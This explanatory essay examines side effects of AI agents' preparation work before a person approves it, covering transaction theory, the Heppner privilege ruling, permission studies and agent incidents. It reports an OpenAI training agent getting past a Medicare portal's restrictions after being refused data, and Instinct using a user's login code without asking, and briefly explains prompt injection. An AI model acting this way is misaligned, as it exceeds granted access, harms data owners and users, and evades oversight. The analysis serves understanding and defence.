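# Side effects that occur before a person approves an AI agent's staged work

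## What a commit step holds back and what happens before it

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks with tools, for example by opening files, searching the web, filling in forms and running commands. Many agents leave the last step to a person. They write an email but leave it to the user to send, fill a shopping basket but don't check out, or prepare a change to a program and ask a developer to accept it. Language models make mistakes, and a person reviewing the work can stop a bad message or a wrong purchase before it goes through.

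*Staging* means having an agent prepare an action in full and hold it until a person releases it. The *commit point* is the moment when the person's approval releases the action, and *preparation* is everything the agent does before then. A *side effect* is any change outside the draft that a step of the work causes, including a change in what somebody knows. For example, if an airline obtains a traveller's passport number while an agent looks up fares, that is a side effect, even though no files on the traveller's computer have changed.

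A refusal at the commit point stops the staged action. It does nothing about the preparation, which has already happened.

### The belief behind the approval button

Staging depends on a judgment about which steps need a person's approval. In the undated thread *How should coding agents enforce approval boundaries* on OpenAI's community forum, a developer asked which actions should always require confirmation. The developer considered reading files, analysing code and drafting a plan safe to automate, but wrote that uploading assets, editing shared website content or opening a pull request (a proposal to merge a code change) creates a durable external change.

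One reply recommended a fixed rule that blocks deleting and sending outright, followed by an approval step for whatever passes. The poster also wanted separate permissions for reading and writing, because "most approval fatigue comes from making people approve reads". The thread has too few posters to show how common these views are, but the argument is good. People who must approve forty harmless reads an hour soon click yes to everything without thinking, so their approvals stop protecting anyone.

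The poster then added a rule that anything leaving the machine or touching shared state should need a hard gate, whatever the verb. This fits awkwardly with the first rule. Taken literally, it would require a gate for a good deal of reading. An agent that opens a web page sends a request off the machine, and an agent whose language model runs in a company's data centre sends that company the text of each file it reads.

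### Actions that nobody can undo

Another reply in the thread called reversibility the most useful guide, since an irreversible change needs full scrutiny however small it looks. Database researchers had worked out a careful version of that idea decades earlier. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) describes how a computer can handle a transaction, which is a group of actions, such as the debit and credit of a bank transfer, whose effects all last if it commits and all disappear if it aborts. Gray took the idea from contract law, in which the parties negotiate and then bind themselves by signing. A staged purchase works in much the same way.

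Gray sorted actions by what the system must do about them after an abort. It doesn't need to undo unprotected actions, such as writing to a scratch file. It can and must undo protected actions, such as changing a database record, so it logs the old value when it makes the change. No system can undo "real" actions. Gray's examples were operating cash dispensers and airplane wings, and in an interview with the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's he added drilling a hole in metal and firing a missile.

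The rule for real actions was to defer them. The system records the actions it intends to take and performs them only once the transaction commits. An agent that holds a finished email until the user clicks Send follows this rule. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) and *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) build it into software that sits between an agent and its tools.

In Gray's scheme, a read leaves the record unchanged, so the log needs no entry for it and an abort has nothing to restore. That is right for a database whose owner wants the contents restored after a failure. But the scheme doesn't account for disclosure. Whoever ran the transaction still has the record's contents after an abort, and that loss matters a great deal when an agent does the reading.

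In 1981 Gray also described a case that did not fit his own model. A customer gives a human travel agent a destination and dates. The agent arranges flights, a car and hotel rooms, collects the tickets and bills a credit card. Then, "not infrequently", the customer cancels. The customer sees all of this as one transaction that should be undone as a whole. But each arrangement is already a finished transaction with an airline or a hotel, and the travel agent cannot annul it alone. The agent has to run another transaction that offsets it, for instance by cancelling the reservation. Gray called this a compensating transaction. He proposed that each step should leave a note of how to compensate for it, with an appeal to a human as the last resort. Until the compensation runs, outsiders can see the reservation and act on it, although the customer has not finally agreed to anything.

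A long wait makes this worse. The bank and airline transactions that Gray knew lasted a second or two, while travel arrangements stay open for days or weeks. He advised against keeping records locked for that long, and accepted that other people would then see unfinished changes. Staging an agent's work for approval also involves a long wait, because the person who must approve it may be in a meeting or asleep.

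Four terms apply these distinctions to agents. An effect is *reversible* if someone can restore the earlier state, as with a file edit when a copy was saved. It is *compensable* if a second action can offset it, often at a cost such as a hotel's cancellation fee. It is *irreversible* if no later action can undo it, and disclosure is the standard example. The fourth term concerns timing. An effect is *deferrable* if it can wait for approval because the agent does not need its result to continue preparing. Sending a confirmation email is irreversible but deferrable, so staging handles it well. A flight search is not deferrable, because the user has nothing to approve without its results.

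### Output that has left the system

Researchers on distributed systems, in which processes on different machines work on one computation, ran into the same limit while studying crashes. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, by Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, describes processes that periodically save their state so that they can resume from it after a crash. If a process goes back to a moment before it sent a message, the recipient must also go back to before it received the message, or it would hold a message that nobody had sent. One rollback can force another, and in the worst case the processes must return to the start of the computation.

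That takes a lot of work, but it succeeds as long as every recipient belongs to the system. A printer, however, cannot take back a character, and a cash machine cannot recover notes a customer has taken. Before a system sends anything to the outside world, it must therefore make sure that it can recover the state from which it sent the output, whatever fails later. This is called the *output commit problem*. It delays output, because the system must first save what it would need for recovery.

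When a person refuses an agent's staged work, the system has to return to an earlier state, as it does after a crash. In both cases, it cannot undo output that has already left the system. An agent that queries search sites, booking services and a remote language model sends output with its first request, though users tend to think output begins when they press Send.

### What "safe" means on the web

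Every request in HTTP, the protocol that browsers and other programs use to request pages from servers, names a method, such as GET, which asks for a page, or POST, which submits data for processing. The HTTP standard, *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022), calls a method "safe" if the client (the program that makes the request) does not ask for, or expect, any change on the server. GET is safe and POST is not. Under the same standard, browsers and similar programs should distinguish safe from unsafe methods when they offer actions to a user, so that the user knows about an unsafe action before it happens. This is very nearly the forum poster's distinction between reading and acting.

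The definition covers only what the client asked for. On receiving a safe request, a server may still do whatever its owner has programmed. Most servers add a line to an access log, Fielding notes, and a click on an advertisement will often charge the advertiser's account. Some website editing software goes further and puts commands into addresses, such as one that ends in "do=delete". A program that follows every link to build a search index would then delete pages as it went. Fielding makes the site's owner responsible for disabling such commands under safe methods, and holds that the client is not accountable for behaviour it did not request. So the word settles who is to blame and is no promise that nothing happened. An agent that follows links during preparation is in the same position as the indexing program. (Some systems ask for more: Kubernetes, which runs software across many machines,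 makes the authors of certain add-ons declare their side effects before it will include them in a preview.)

The term "safe" also doesn't cover the data a request carries. A search form that uses GET copies the user's words, which may be sensitive, into the address. According to *The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2026), addresses are more likely to be logged than the content of a request. They may also end up in bookmarks. The new QUERY method lowers that risk by moving the data into the body of the request, and it also counts as safe. A program can therefore use a safe request to send a server more private text than an address could comfortably hold, and the server's operator will still receive that text.

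### The refusal test

The same questions apply to all these effects, whichever system they pass through. If the person refuses at the commit point, what remains, who bears it, and which earlier step would have prevented it?

What remains after a refusal is any difference between the resulting world and one in which the agent never started. It matters who is affected, because it is often not the person who clicks No. A hotel may have turned a guest away, or a colleague's private message may now be in a company's records. Looking for an earlier step often turns up an easy change, such as opening one file fewer.

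The test proves that the final approval had no control over the effects that remain after a refusal, but not that the agent did worse than its user would have done. People who plan a trip by hand also leave traces in search logs and sometimes reserve rooms they never take.

In an invented example, Marta asks an agent to arrange a three-day trip to Lisbon to visit a client. The agent runs on a remote service that keeps a record of each session. It reads her calendar to find free days, opens a scan of her passport to have the details ready, and searches several travel sites. It places a *hold*, a temporary reservation that expires if no purchase follows, on each of two hotel rooms. Then it saves a draft email to the client in Marta's mailbox and asks for permission to book and send. Marta has changed her mind and refuses.

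| Step (invented) | What remains after the refusal | Who bears it | What would have prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the calendar | A copy of her appointments in the service's records | Marta and the people she was due to meet | Giving the agent only her free dates |
| Opens the passport scan | Her passport number, photograph and date of birth in the same records | Marta | Leaving the scan closed until she approves a booking |
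| Searches travel sites | Log entries with her dates and destination; perhaps a charge to an advertiser | Marta, slightly; the advertiser | Fewer sites, and no name or account attached to the search |
| Holds two hotel rooms | Two rooms off sale until the holds end, and any fee in the hotel's terms | The hotels, other travellers, Marta if there is a fee | Holding one room, or none before approval |
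| Saves a draft email | A draft on the mail server, open to anyone who shares the mailbox | Marta and the client | Showing the text only on the approval screen |

The approval button prevented any charge to Marta's card and kept anything from reaching the client. Of the remaining effects, those that look most like actions are the easiest to undo, since the agent can release the rooms and delete the draft. The agent can't undo its reading in the same way. Marta can ask the service to erase its record, and it may well do so, but she can't check that it has.

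The passport scan was the clearest case of an effect that could have been deferred, because the agent needed nothing from it until the booking. The agent did need the calendar earlier, though a list of free dates would have been enough. The holds are harder to judge. If the agent delays them until Marta approves, the rooms may be gone or more expensive by then, and she will have approved an offer that no longer exists. Whether to delay them depends on how long she takes to answer and how much an idle room costs the hotel.

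*Prompt injection* is an attack in which somebody hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page or an email, and the agent then follows them. It works because a language model receives its user's request and the material it reads as one run of text, and cannot dependably tell whose words carry authority. An attacker who succeeds during preparation can make the agent send out private data before any approval screen appears. Most side effects of preparation happen without an attacker, though. Nobody meant any harm in Marta's case, and a defence that looks only for hidden instructions would have found nothing wrong with her trip.

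## Drafting with an outside AI service: United States v. Heppner

Marta could not take back what the AI service had received before she refused, including a passport number. In a New York criminal case, a similar disclosure helped federal prosecutors win the right to read a defendant's notes on his own defence.

The defendant, Bradley Heppner, was the former chairman of GWG Holdings, which sold bonds to small investors and went bankrupt in 2022. As Rakoff (2026) recounts in *United States v. Heppner*, Heppner received a grand jury subpoena (a demand for evidence in a criminal investigation) in 2025 and learned that he was the target. Without any suggestion from his lawyers, he typed about his case into the public version of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to prepare reports on his defence strategy and the factual and legal arguments he might make. He later gave the contents to his lawyers.

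In early November 2025 FBI agents arrested Heppner, searched his home and seized papers and devices, including about 31 of these documents. His lawyers claimed the documents were privileged, and the prosecutors agreed to set them aside unread until a judge ruled. On 6 February 2026 the prosecutors asked for a ruling. The defence filed no response before the hearing four days later, according to Mondaq's *Public AI Use Not Privileged*. Judge Jed Rakoff ruled for the government at the hearing and explained why in a written opinion on 17 February. He knew of no earlier case on the question.

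### The same order of events with an agent

Heppner used a chatbot, not an agent. He decided what to type, Anthropic's servers received it, and Claude returned text that he later passed on.

Suppose Heppner had instead asked an agent to write a memo to his lawyers and wait for his approval before sending it. With a hosted model, which runs on the provider's computers, the agent would send the provider each file it opened, as Marta's did, and the model's reply would determine what it opened next. By the time Heppner could approve or reject the finished memo, the provider would already have the text of every file the agent had opened.

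In both cases the provider receives the information before there is a draft to approve. Rakoff applied the legal test at that same point, asking whether the exchanges with Claude were privileged "at the time they took place", so nothing Heppner did with the results afterwards could make the exchanges privileged.

Using an agent is riskier because Heppner chose everything he sent to Anthropic, whereas a person who points an agent at a folder may have forgotten that it contains a letter from a lawyer. Rakoff stressed that Heppner acted of his own volition, so a client whose agent found the letter on its own could argue in court that he never chose to share it. That argument would be harder to make if he had given the agent permission to open everything in the folder.

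### The three conditions for privilege

Attorney-client privilege allows a client to withhold certain communications with a lawyer from the opposing side. The communication must be between the client and the lawyer, they must intend to keep it confidential and actually do so, and its purpose must be to obtain or give legal advice. Courts apply the privilege narrowly because it keeps relevant evidence from them. Rakoff found that Heppner's documents failed at least two of these conditions and perhaps all three.

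Claude is not an attorney, and a discussion of legal questions between two non-attorneys isn't privileged. Rakoff wrote that this alone defeated the privilege claim. Some commentators had objected that using Claude is more like using an online word processor than talking to someone. He replied that using a word processor doesn't make a document privileged either, and that every recognised privilege depends on a trusting relationship between humans, such as that between a client and a licensed professional who owes the client duties.

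That reply deals with only half of the objection. Everyone accepts that a word processor doesn't create privilege. The harder question is whether a client who uses one to write to a lawyer loses the privilege the letter would otherwise have had. Rakoff answers that question in his discussion of confidentiality.

On confidentiality, Rakoff relied on the privacy policy that Claude's users accept. In the version he cited, from February 2025, Anthropic said that it collected both users' inputs and Claude's outputs and used them for training. It also reserved the right to disclose the data to third parties, including government regulators, and to do so in connection with disputes or litigation even without a subpoena. Rakoff concluded that Heppner could not reasonably have expected confidentiality. He contrasted the documents with confidential notes that a client writes to show a lawyer, because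 Heppner had first shared the equivalent of his notes with a third party.

This contrast matters most for staged work, because it suggests that the same words, meant for the same lawyer, could have had a better claim to protection if written on paper. The FBI found the documents at Heppner's home, and nothing in the opinion indicates that anyone at Anthropic read his text or passed it on. Rakoff found it enough that Heppner had handed over the information on terms that allowed further disclosure.

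Rakoff thought the question of purpose was closer. Heppner's lawyers said that he had used Claude for the express purpose of talking to them. But they conceded that they had not told him to do so, so Rakoff asked whether Heppner had wanted legal advice from Claude itself. He pointed out that Claude disclaims giving legal advice, and that when prosecutors asked whether it could, it replied that it wasn't a lawyer and that the user should consult one. These disclaimers are weak evidence of what Heppner wanted, since people often seek advice from sources that disclaim giving it. The question of purpose did not affect the result, though, because the claim had already failed on the other two conditions.

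### Sharing the drafts with lawyers, and footnote 3

Heppner's lawyers also argued that the material was privileged because he had shared it with them. Rakoff rejected this under the long-settled rule that giving an unprivileged document to a lawyer doesn't make it privileged. Otherwise, a suspect could protect any incriminating paper by handing it to one. For an agent's user, this means that approving the memo and sending it to the right person would not undo the effect of the earlier disclosure.

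The third footnote of the opinion addresses whether Heppner lost privilege over information his lawyers had given him. At the hearing, his counsel said in passing that the documents included such information. A lawyer's view of which charge is hardest to answer, for example, is ordinarily privileged when the lawyer tells the client. Rakoff wrote that even if some of what Heppner typed had been privileged, Heppner waived (gave up) the privilege when he entered it into Claude, since telling Anthropic was no different from telling any other outsider.

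So the reports were never privileged, but the lawyers' advice may have lost its privilege when Heppner typed it in. In his brief footnote, Rakoff did not say how far that loss extends, or whether prosecutors could also demand the lawyers' original emails on the same subject. This is a serious concern for anyone who asks an agent for a memo on a legal dispute, because a competent agent would look in those emails first.

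### The separate ruling on work product

A second protection, the work product doctrine, covers material prepared for litigation. Rakoff followed the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, which has described the doctrine as protecting material prepared "by or at the behest of counsel". Heppner had prepared his documents on his own initiative. His counsel also conceded that the documents affected the lawyers' later strategy but did not reflect their strategy when Heppner wrote them.

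Heppner relied on a rule under which defendants need not hand over their own defence documents in discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. Rakoff held that the rule didn't apply because the government had seized the documents under a search warrant. Heppner also relied on *Shih v. Petal Card*, a 2021 decision from the same district that protected a plaintiff's litigation materials without requiring proof that a lawyer had directed the work. Rakoff disagreed with that decision because, he reasoned, the doctrine exists to give lawyers room to think.

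As JD Supra's *Still in the Blast Zone* points out, the judge found that the documents had never qualified for work product protection, not that Heppner had waived it. On that reasoning, the same reports in a paper notebook would not have qualified either. By using Claude, Heppner therefore lost only the attorney-client privilege that his notes might have had and any privilege in the advice he typed in.

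### Two judges who protected AI-assisted drafts

On 10 February, the same day as Rakoff's hearing, Anthony Patti, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan, decided *Warner v. Gilbarco*. Sohyon Warner had sued for employment discrimination and was representing herself. The defendants asked for all documents and information about her use of AI tools. Warner replied that ChatGPT was only a drafting tool and that the other side could not discover her thought process, according to *An Overview of GenAI Issues in the Courtroom*.

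Patti refused the request on several grounds, according to The Employer Handbook's post *The Civil Case That Brings Some Sanity to the AI Privilege Debate*. The defendants had filed their motion after the discovery deadline, and they sought Warner's own analysis of her case, which is work product. Warner had not waived protection by using ChatGPT, because a person waives work product only by disclosing it to an adversary or in a way likely to reach one. Patti called AI programs "tools, not persons". He also warned, in a passage quoted in Paul, Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes*, that if uploading text waived protection, little work drafted in modern software would remain protected.

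The point about adversaries is stronger than the one about tools. Even if a program is not a person, a company runs it, and Patti acknowledged that there may be administrators in the background. Warner was protected because those administrators were not her opponents.

Dominguez Braswell (2026), a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, reached a similar result on 30 March in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc*, in which Archie Morgan was suing his former employer, also without a lawyer. She accepted that the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini collect users' data for training and other purposes, but not that this ends all expectation of privacy. She reasoned that nearly all electronic communication now passes through another company's systems, and that people do not give up their privacy by using Gmail. She thought chatbot users had an even stronger claim to privacy because the products invite people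 to confide in them. She also found it highly unlikely that an adversary would obtain the text unless legal process compelled its disclosure.

These rulings conflict with Rakoff's less than they appear to. Disclosure to almost any outsider can defeat attorney-client privilege, but work-product protection survives unless the disclosure helps an adversary. Patti did not address attorney-client privilege, as McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI’s Evidentiary Issues* (2026) notes, and Dominguez Braswell was also ruling on work product. Her remarks on Gmail are in tension with Rakoff's view of confidentiality, but she did not have to decide whether Heppner's conversations were privileged.

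The judges disagree about whether a person's own preparation can be work product. Dominguez Braswell distinguished Heppner's case for two reasons. It was a criminal case, and the rule for civil cases expressly covers material that a party prepares. Heppner had also acted apart from his lawyers, while a person without a lawyer is both party and advocate. Her first reason doesn't remove the conflict, because Rakoff rejected *Shih*, a civil case under that same rule.

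Morgan won only in part. He appeared to have already put some of V2X's confidential information into an AI system, and Dominguez Braswell ordered him to name the tool so that V2X could assess the damage. She also barred him from entering such information into mainstream services like standard ChatGPT. The confidential information included medical details and private personnel information, so an upload could expose people who had no part in the lawsuit. In *Warner*, too, the court had barred the parties in October 2025 from uploading confidential documents to any AI platform, according to the law firm Kirkland (2026). Both courts protected the litigant's own thinking, but they set limits in advance on uploading the other side's information.

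### Does a provider count as a listener?

In April 2026 Bridget Mary McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, and Shlomo Klapper, whose company makes AI software for courts, published a critique of Rakoff's opinion. They argued that he had treated a computational tool as a human listener. In their view, a client should lose privilege only if using the technology creates the risks that the third-party rule guards against: that the recipient might testify, have to produce the information, or choose to pass it on. They wrote that Claude cannot testify or decide to reveal a confidence, and that Microsoft and Google reserve similar rights over data in their online services.

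Langan, Herrera and Nugent (2026), in *Gen-AI Functions as an Interlocutor*, concede that the terms are similar but think training makes a difference. Researchers have extracted training text word for word from several language models, and one study recovered substantial portions of copyrighted books from models that included Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A distinctive sentence from one user's conversation might therefore appear in a later model's reply to somebody else. Langan and his co-authors call this risk theoretical and acknowledge that it may be very small. They also mention that chatbots with memory across sessions might have to disclose what a user typed earlier.

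The studies of books are weak evidence about a private chat, which may appear in a model's training data once or never. Anthropic's own records are a simpler problem for McCormack and Klapper, because Anthropic collects the conversations and a court can order it to produce them. They list compelled production as a risk, and Dominguez Braswell made an exception for it when she called disclosure to an adversary unlikely.

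### The case after February

A Manhattan jury convicted Heppner of securities fraud and other charges on 7 May 2026, as Eslinger (2026) reported in *Ex-Beneficient CEO Convicted In $150M Shell Co. Fraud*. The court was due to sentence him on 21 October but postponed the hearing without setting a new date after he changed lawyers. Kelly (2026) reported in *GWG’s Heppner hires Puff Daddy’s attorneys as criminal sentencing looms* that he plans to appeal. On 20 November, Rutz (2026) reported in *Beneficient Founder Wins Legal Fee Ruling In Chancery* that a Delaware magistrate had found him entitled to have two company affiliates advance his defence costs. Defendants in federal cases ordinarily appeal after sentencing, so the Second Circuit would not normally have reviewed the February ruling by then.

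Other judges can disagree with Rakoff in the meantime. Advocate Magazine's *Defending client-AI communications in California discovery* calls the facts in Heppner unusually bad for the privilege claim and argues that clients have a stronger claim under California law. By June 2026, courts in civil cases were tending to protect a litigant's legal strategy while allowing discovery of whether the litigant had used AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ Public AI Bans During Discovery Zero in on Privacy Risk*.

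### What would have changed the outcome before drafting

Rakoff wrote that if Heppner's lawyers had directed him to use Claude, it "might arguably" have functioned like a skilled professional working as the lawyers' agent, whose work can fall within the privilege. The privacy policy would still have been a difficulty. An instruction from the lawyers would also have helped the work product claim, where the test was whether counsel had asked for the material.

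Commentators infer more from the opinion than Rakoff wrote. A commentary in the National Law Review argues that the ruling depended on the consumer privacy terms and on the fact that no lawyer had directed Heppner's use of the service, and that changing either would change the analysis. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* argues that using a business service with stronger confidentiality terms would not count as disclosure to a third party under the ruling, though the court's approach would still apply to non-lawyers who used one. The second view is closer to the text. Rakoff did not discuss business contracts, and he wrote that the lack of a lawyer was enough to defeat the claim, so better terms alone would probably not have protected Heppner's reports. They might well have preserved the privilege in the advice he typed in.

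The terms differ a good deal. Langan and colleagues note that Anthropic by default does not train its models on what customers enter into its commercial products. In *Morgan*, both sides proposed to keep confidential material away from any service that would train on it, and V2X also wanted the user to be able to delete the material from the system. Kirkland's *A Federal Court Charts a Path on AI* (2026) reports that Dominguez Braswell approved language permitting AI use if certain confidentiality measures are in place.

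Heppner could also have run a language model on his own computer. Rakoff did not consider this, so its effect has to be inferred from his reasoning. No provider would have received the text, so neither the privacy policy argument nor the waiver in footnote 3 would have applied. The reports would have resembled the private notes for a lawyer that Rakoff contrasted with Heppner's documents. They still would not have qualified as work product in his court, because no lawyer had asked for them. The FBI would still have found them on the devices it seized, and Heppner would have needed the privilege to keep prosecutors from reading them.

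## Reading private files and messages: the Medicare portal and a login code

Bradley Heppner typed everything that Anthropic received from him. In two incidents in 2026, however, agents read material that nobody had given them, and people objected to the reading itself. Neither agent was staging its work for approval, so no approval step failed. The refusal test still applies if one imagines an approval step at the end and asks what a refusal would have prevented.

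### The Medicare statistics portal

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency responsible for it, publishes Medicare statistics through an online portal. In June 2026 OpenAI was training its models to answer questions about Australian health data and government spending, according to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*. One agent's task was to research medical spending.

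The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then got past the restrictions on the Medicare portal. This happened between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, when it was still 18 June at OpenAI's offices in California. These details come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

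The agent copied non-public health statistics and internal files, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). In a later email to Services Australia, OpenAI's security team wrote that the agent had read parts of the portal's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server and read it back. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient-level records, personal information or passwords. That finding comes from the company's own review, but it fits the officials' account that the portal held only aggregated figures.

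Nobody noticed the access for almost two months, until OpenAI found it on 11 August while reviewing what its models had done in training. OpenAI waited until 10 September to tell Services Australia, writing to an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff saw the message about 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the delay and said investigators would also ask why the government's own systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

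In October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee in Sydney that the company should have handled the matter better. He said OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests, and an alarm goes off if they use the internet in an unexpected way. He said this monitoring let the company warn the state of New South Wales within 48 hours about another improper access.

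HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review in November. They include deadlines for reporting such incidents. Another would make it an offence for a company to develop a model that causes harm without taking reasonable steps to prevent it, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*. HeadTopics also reports that the agent had broken no current law. The federal police gave a narrower reason for not having opened an investigation, which was that nobody had formally reported a crime.

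### An approval that OpenAI could not give

Suppose OpenAI had staged this work, so that a researcher had to approve the agent's answer before anyone used it. If the researcher had refused, OpenAI would still have had the copied files in its records, and Services Australia would still have had to investigate and repair its portal. Someone could have deleted the test file, but the agency had no comparable way to take back what OpenAI's systems had received.

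The researcher might not have refused, either, because a table of medical spending looks much the same whether its figures came from a public page or a private file. But if the answer had listed its sources, a careful reader could have spotted the private ones during a final review in June, and Services Australia might have heard about the breach months earlier.

It could not have served as permission, because the files belonged to Services Australia and nobody at OpenAI had the authority to let an agent open them. The agent had also already been refused data. At that point it should have stopped, or a person at OpenAI should have asked the data's owner for access.

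Kwon's alarm comes much closer to that moment than any review of the finished answer would. But an alarm alerts a person only after the agent has done something unexpected. Unless the system also cuts the connection, the agent can finish reading before anyone responds.

### The login code in the inbox

The second incident involved Instinct, Spear Street Technology's personal assistant for consumers, which connects to a user's email, messages and calendar. According to Business Insider, a user asked Instinct to cancel some event RSVPs, and the agent took a one-time login code from the user's Gmail without asking.

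A website emails a login code to check that the person logging in controls the mailbox. An agent that can read the mailbox passes the check even if the owner doesn't know it is trying to log in.

An approval screen at the end would probably have made no difference to the complaint. It would have listed the events to be canceled, and the user did want to cancel them. The user objected to how the agent got in, which the screen would not have covered. If the user had changed their mind and refused, the RSVPs would have stood, but the agent would already have logged in as the user. Deleting the email would not have helped, since the agent had already used the code. The user would have had to discover the login session and end it.

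The incident also shows a weakness in the division between reading and writing that the developer on OpenAI's forum wanted. Permission to read a mailbox can let an agent log in to every account that sends login codes there, and once logged in, the agent can change things.

Instinct does sometimes ask for a login code. In Creator Economy's *Instinct vs Grok Bot vs ChatGPT vs Hermes*, a reviewer told it to cancel a Google subscription. The agent asked for the reviewer's two-factor code (a second proof of identity on top of a password) and, when that didn't work, for the Google password. It then cancelled the subscription. The reviewer disliked having to trust Instinct with these, but could have refused either request before the agent got into the account. Two anecdotes can't establish how often Instinct asks, but they suggest that a user shouldn't count on it.

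In Hindustan Times' *AI agents are offering to run your life. Should you let them?*, another reviewer had Dots, OpenAI's rival assistant, find the account pages for cancelling several subscriptions and left the unsubscribe button for a human to click. This protected the subscriptions from a mistaken cancellation, but the agent had already seen the account pages by then.

### What stays after a user disconnects

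Revoking an agent's access only stops it from collecting more data. According to Instinct's privacy policy, as quoted by Creator Economy, disconnecting a service "does not automatically delete data collected from that integration", although users can delete it on a page in the app. Some users reported that Instinct had kept and summarised their emails after they revoked access, according to SC Media's *Instinct AI assistant faces privacy concerns*, which relays a TechCrunch report. These are users' claims, but the policy makes it easy to believe that Instinct at least kept the emails.

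In an Associated Press article published by KSL, University of Toronto professor Ebrahim Bagheri said that an agent with access to a credit card account reads the whole transaction history within seconds. The user can cut off access later, but there is "no taking back" what the agent has seen. Veronica Rivera of Georgia Tech said in the same article that an agent reading someone's inbox also reads what friends and family wrote, even if they never agreed to it. Those friends and family wouldn't see an approval screen and couldn't revoke the agent's access.

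### Reading as an act in data protection law

For Gray, a read needed no entry in the log because it left the database unchanged. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, however, reading personal data counts as processing even if the reader changes nothing and passes nothing on. Article 4 defines "processing" as any operation performed on personal data, and its examples include retrieval and "consultation", which means looking up or reading a record.

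Under the GDPR, the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to process the data, needs a lawful basis when the processing takes place. If a company's agent opens a customer's medical letter while drafting a reply and an employee then rejects the draft, the rejection doesn't affect whether the company was entitled to open the letter. Deleting the copy doesn't settle that question either, because the GDPR counts erasure as a further processing operation.

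Reading can still be lawful under the rule if consent, a contract or another basis justifies it. The rule covers only information about identifiable people, so it would not apply to statistics like Medicare's if nobody could be identified from them. The regulation also exempts purely personal or household activity. That exemption may cover a person who has an agent sort the family's email, but a company that supplies the agent can't rely on it for its own processing.

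### How well people decide in advance

If reading private data is what causes the harm, someone has to decide whether to allow it before the agent reads anything. That helps only if people decide sensibly. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do.

The researchers recruited 205 people in the United States through an online survey service and excluded two for invalid answers. On a website, participants pretended to train a personal assistant by answering 20 permission questions about tasks such as booking travel or filing taxes. For each type of data, they could choose to share it always, share it but have the assistant ask next time, refuse but have it ask next time, or never share it. In five of the questions, the assistant requested both data that the task needed and data that it did not.

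In all, 95.1% of the participants chose "always share" at least once. Only 3.0% of participants never handed over unneeded data, and 90% did so on at least 15.4% of the requests they saw. Help Net Security's *How researchers are teaching AI agents to ask for permission* gives a lower figure, saying about 90% handed over unneeded data in at least some scenarios. No participant gave the right permission for every type of data.

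Participants were warier when the assistant requested irrelevant data in addition to what it needed. The proportion who chose "never share" at least once was 78.8% for these requests, compared with 68.0% when the assistant requested only necessary data, even though each person saw only five questions of the first kind and fifteen of the second. The proportion who chose "always share" at least once was also lower, at 74.4% compared with 82.8%, but this is weaker evidence because participants had fewer chances to choose it when the request included irrelevant data.

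Before deciding on permissions, participants picked out the data they thought a task required. They still shared items they had correctly judged unnecessary more than a third of the time, and they shared items they wrongly believed the task needed in about 78% of cases.

The study's design encouraged caution. The researchers asked about privacy at the start to put people on their guard, and every permission question included a warning that the assistant might request too much. But the tasks were imaginary, and people may take more care when a stranger could really receive their bank details. The study also concerned sharing data with outside tools, and assumed that the agent already had the data in its memory. With a hosted agent, the provider would therefore have the data before the permission question appeared, just as Anthropic had Heppner's notes.

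People were more careful with documents they recognised as sensitive. They withheld passport information in 54.0% of requests, although some tasks required it. When a travel task involved fetching files from cloud storage, typically passport scans or visa records, people chose "always share" in only 17.8% of decisions and allowed access once in 56.3%. Marta, whose agent opened her passport scan long before any booking, might well have refused if it had asked her about that one file.

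### Narrower permission

Wu and colleagues doubt that asking the user every time can work, because an agent may need many pieces of data for one request. They propose software that learns a person's choices and then decides for them. It matched participants' "always" and "never" decisions 85.1% of the time, but it would have shared 15.2% of the items they had said never to share. Accuracy reached 94.4% when the software answered only if it was confident, which covered about a quarter of the requests. The rate of wrongly shared items matters more than the overall accuracy, because a mistaken grant can cause a disclosure that nobody can reverse, while a mistaken refusal only interrupts the user.

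Meta's agent Muse separates permission to read from permission to write, and users can limit either to one task, service, transaction or period, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). To limit approval fatigue, Muse asks before taking sensitive actions but carries out lower-risk ones the user has already authorised.

Broad permission can cause problems even when it is given in advance. Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, let Muse sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. KSL reports that the agent accepted an offer and gave the buyer Robb's home address, and the buyer turned up outside the house late at night. Meta told Robb that the cause was the "always allow" permissions he had granted at the start, when his pickup address was in a template for replies to buyers. Robb had made his decision before the agent acted, as he should have,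 but he misunderstood what he was allowing and assumed that Muse would check with him first.

A permission is easier to understand when it names the material it covers. For the RSVPs, Instinct could have had access to messages from the event sites, except for login codes, and asked the user to type in a code if a site required one. This would have interrupted the user once, when the agent was about to act as them on another website. The Medicare agent needed a limit set by OpenAI rather than by a user. OpenAI could have restricted it to published pages or made it stop whenever a site refused a request.

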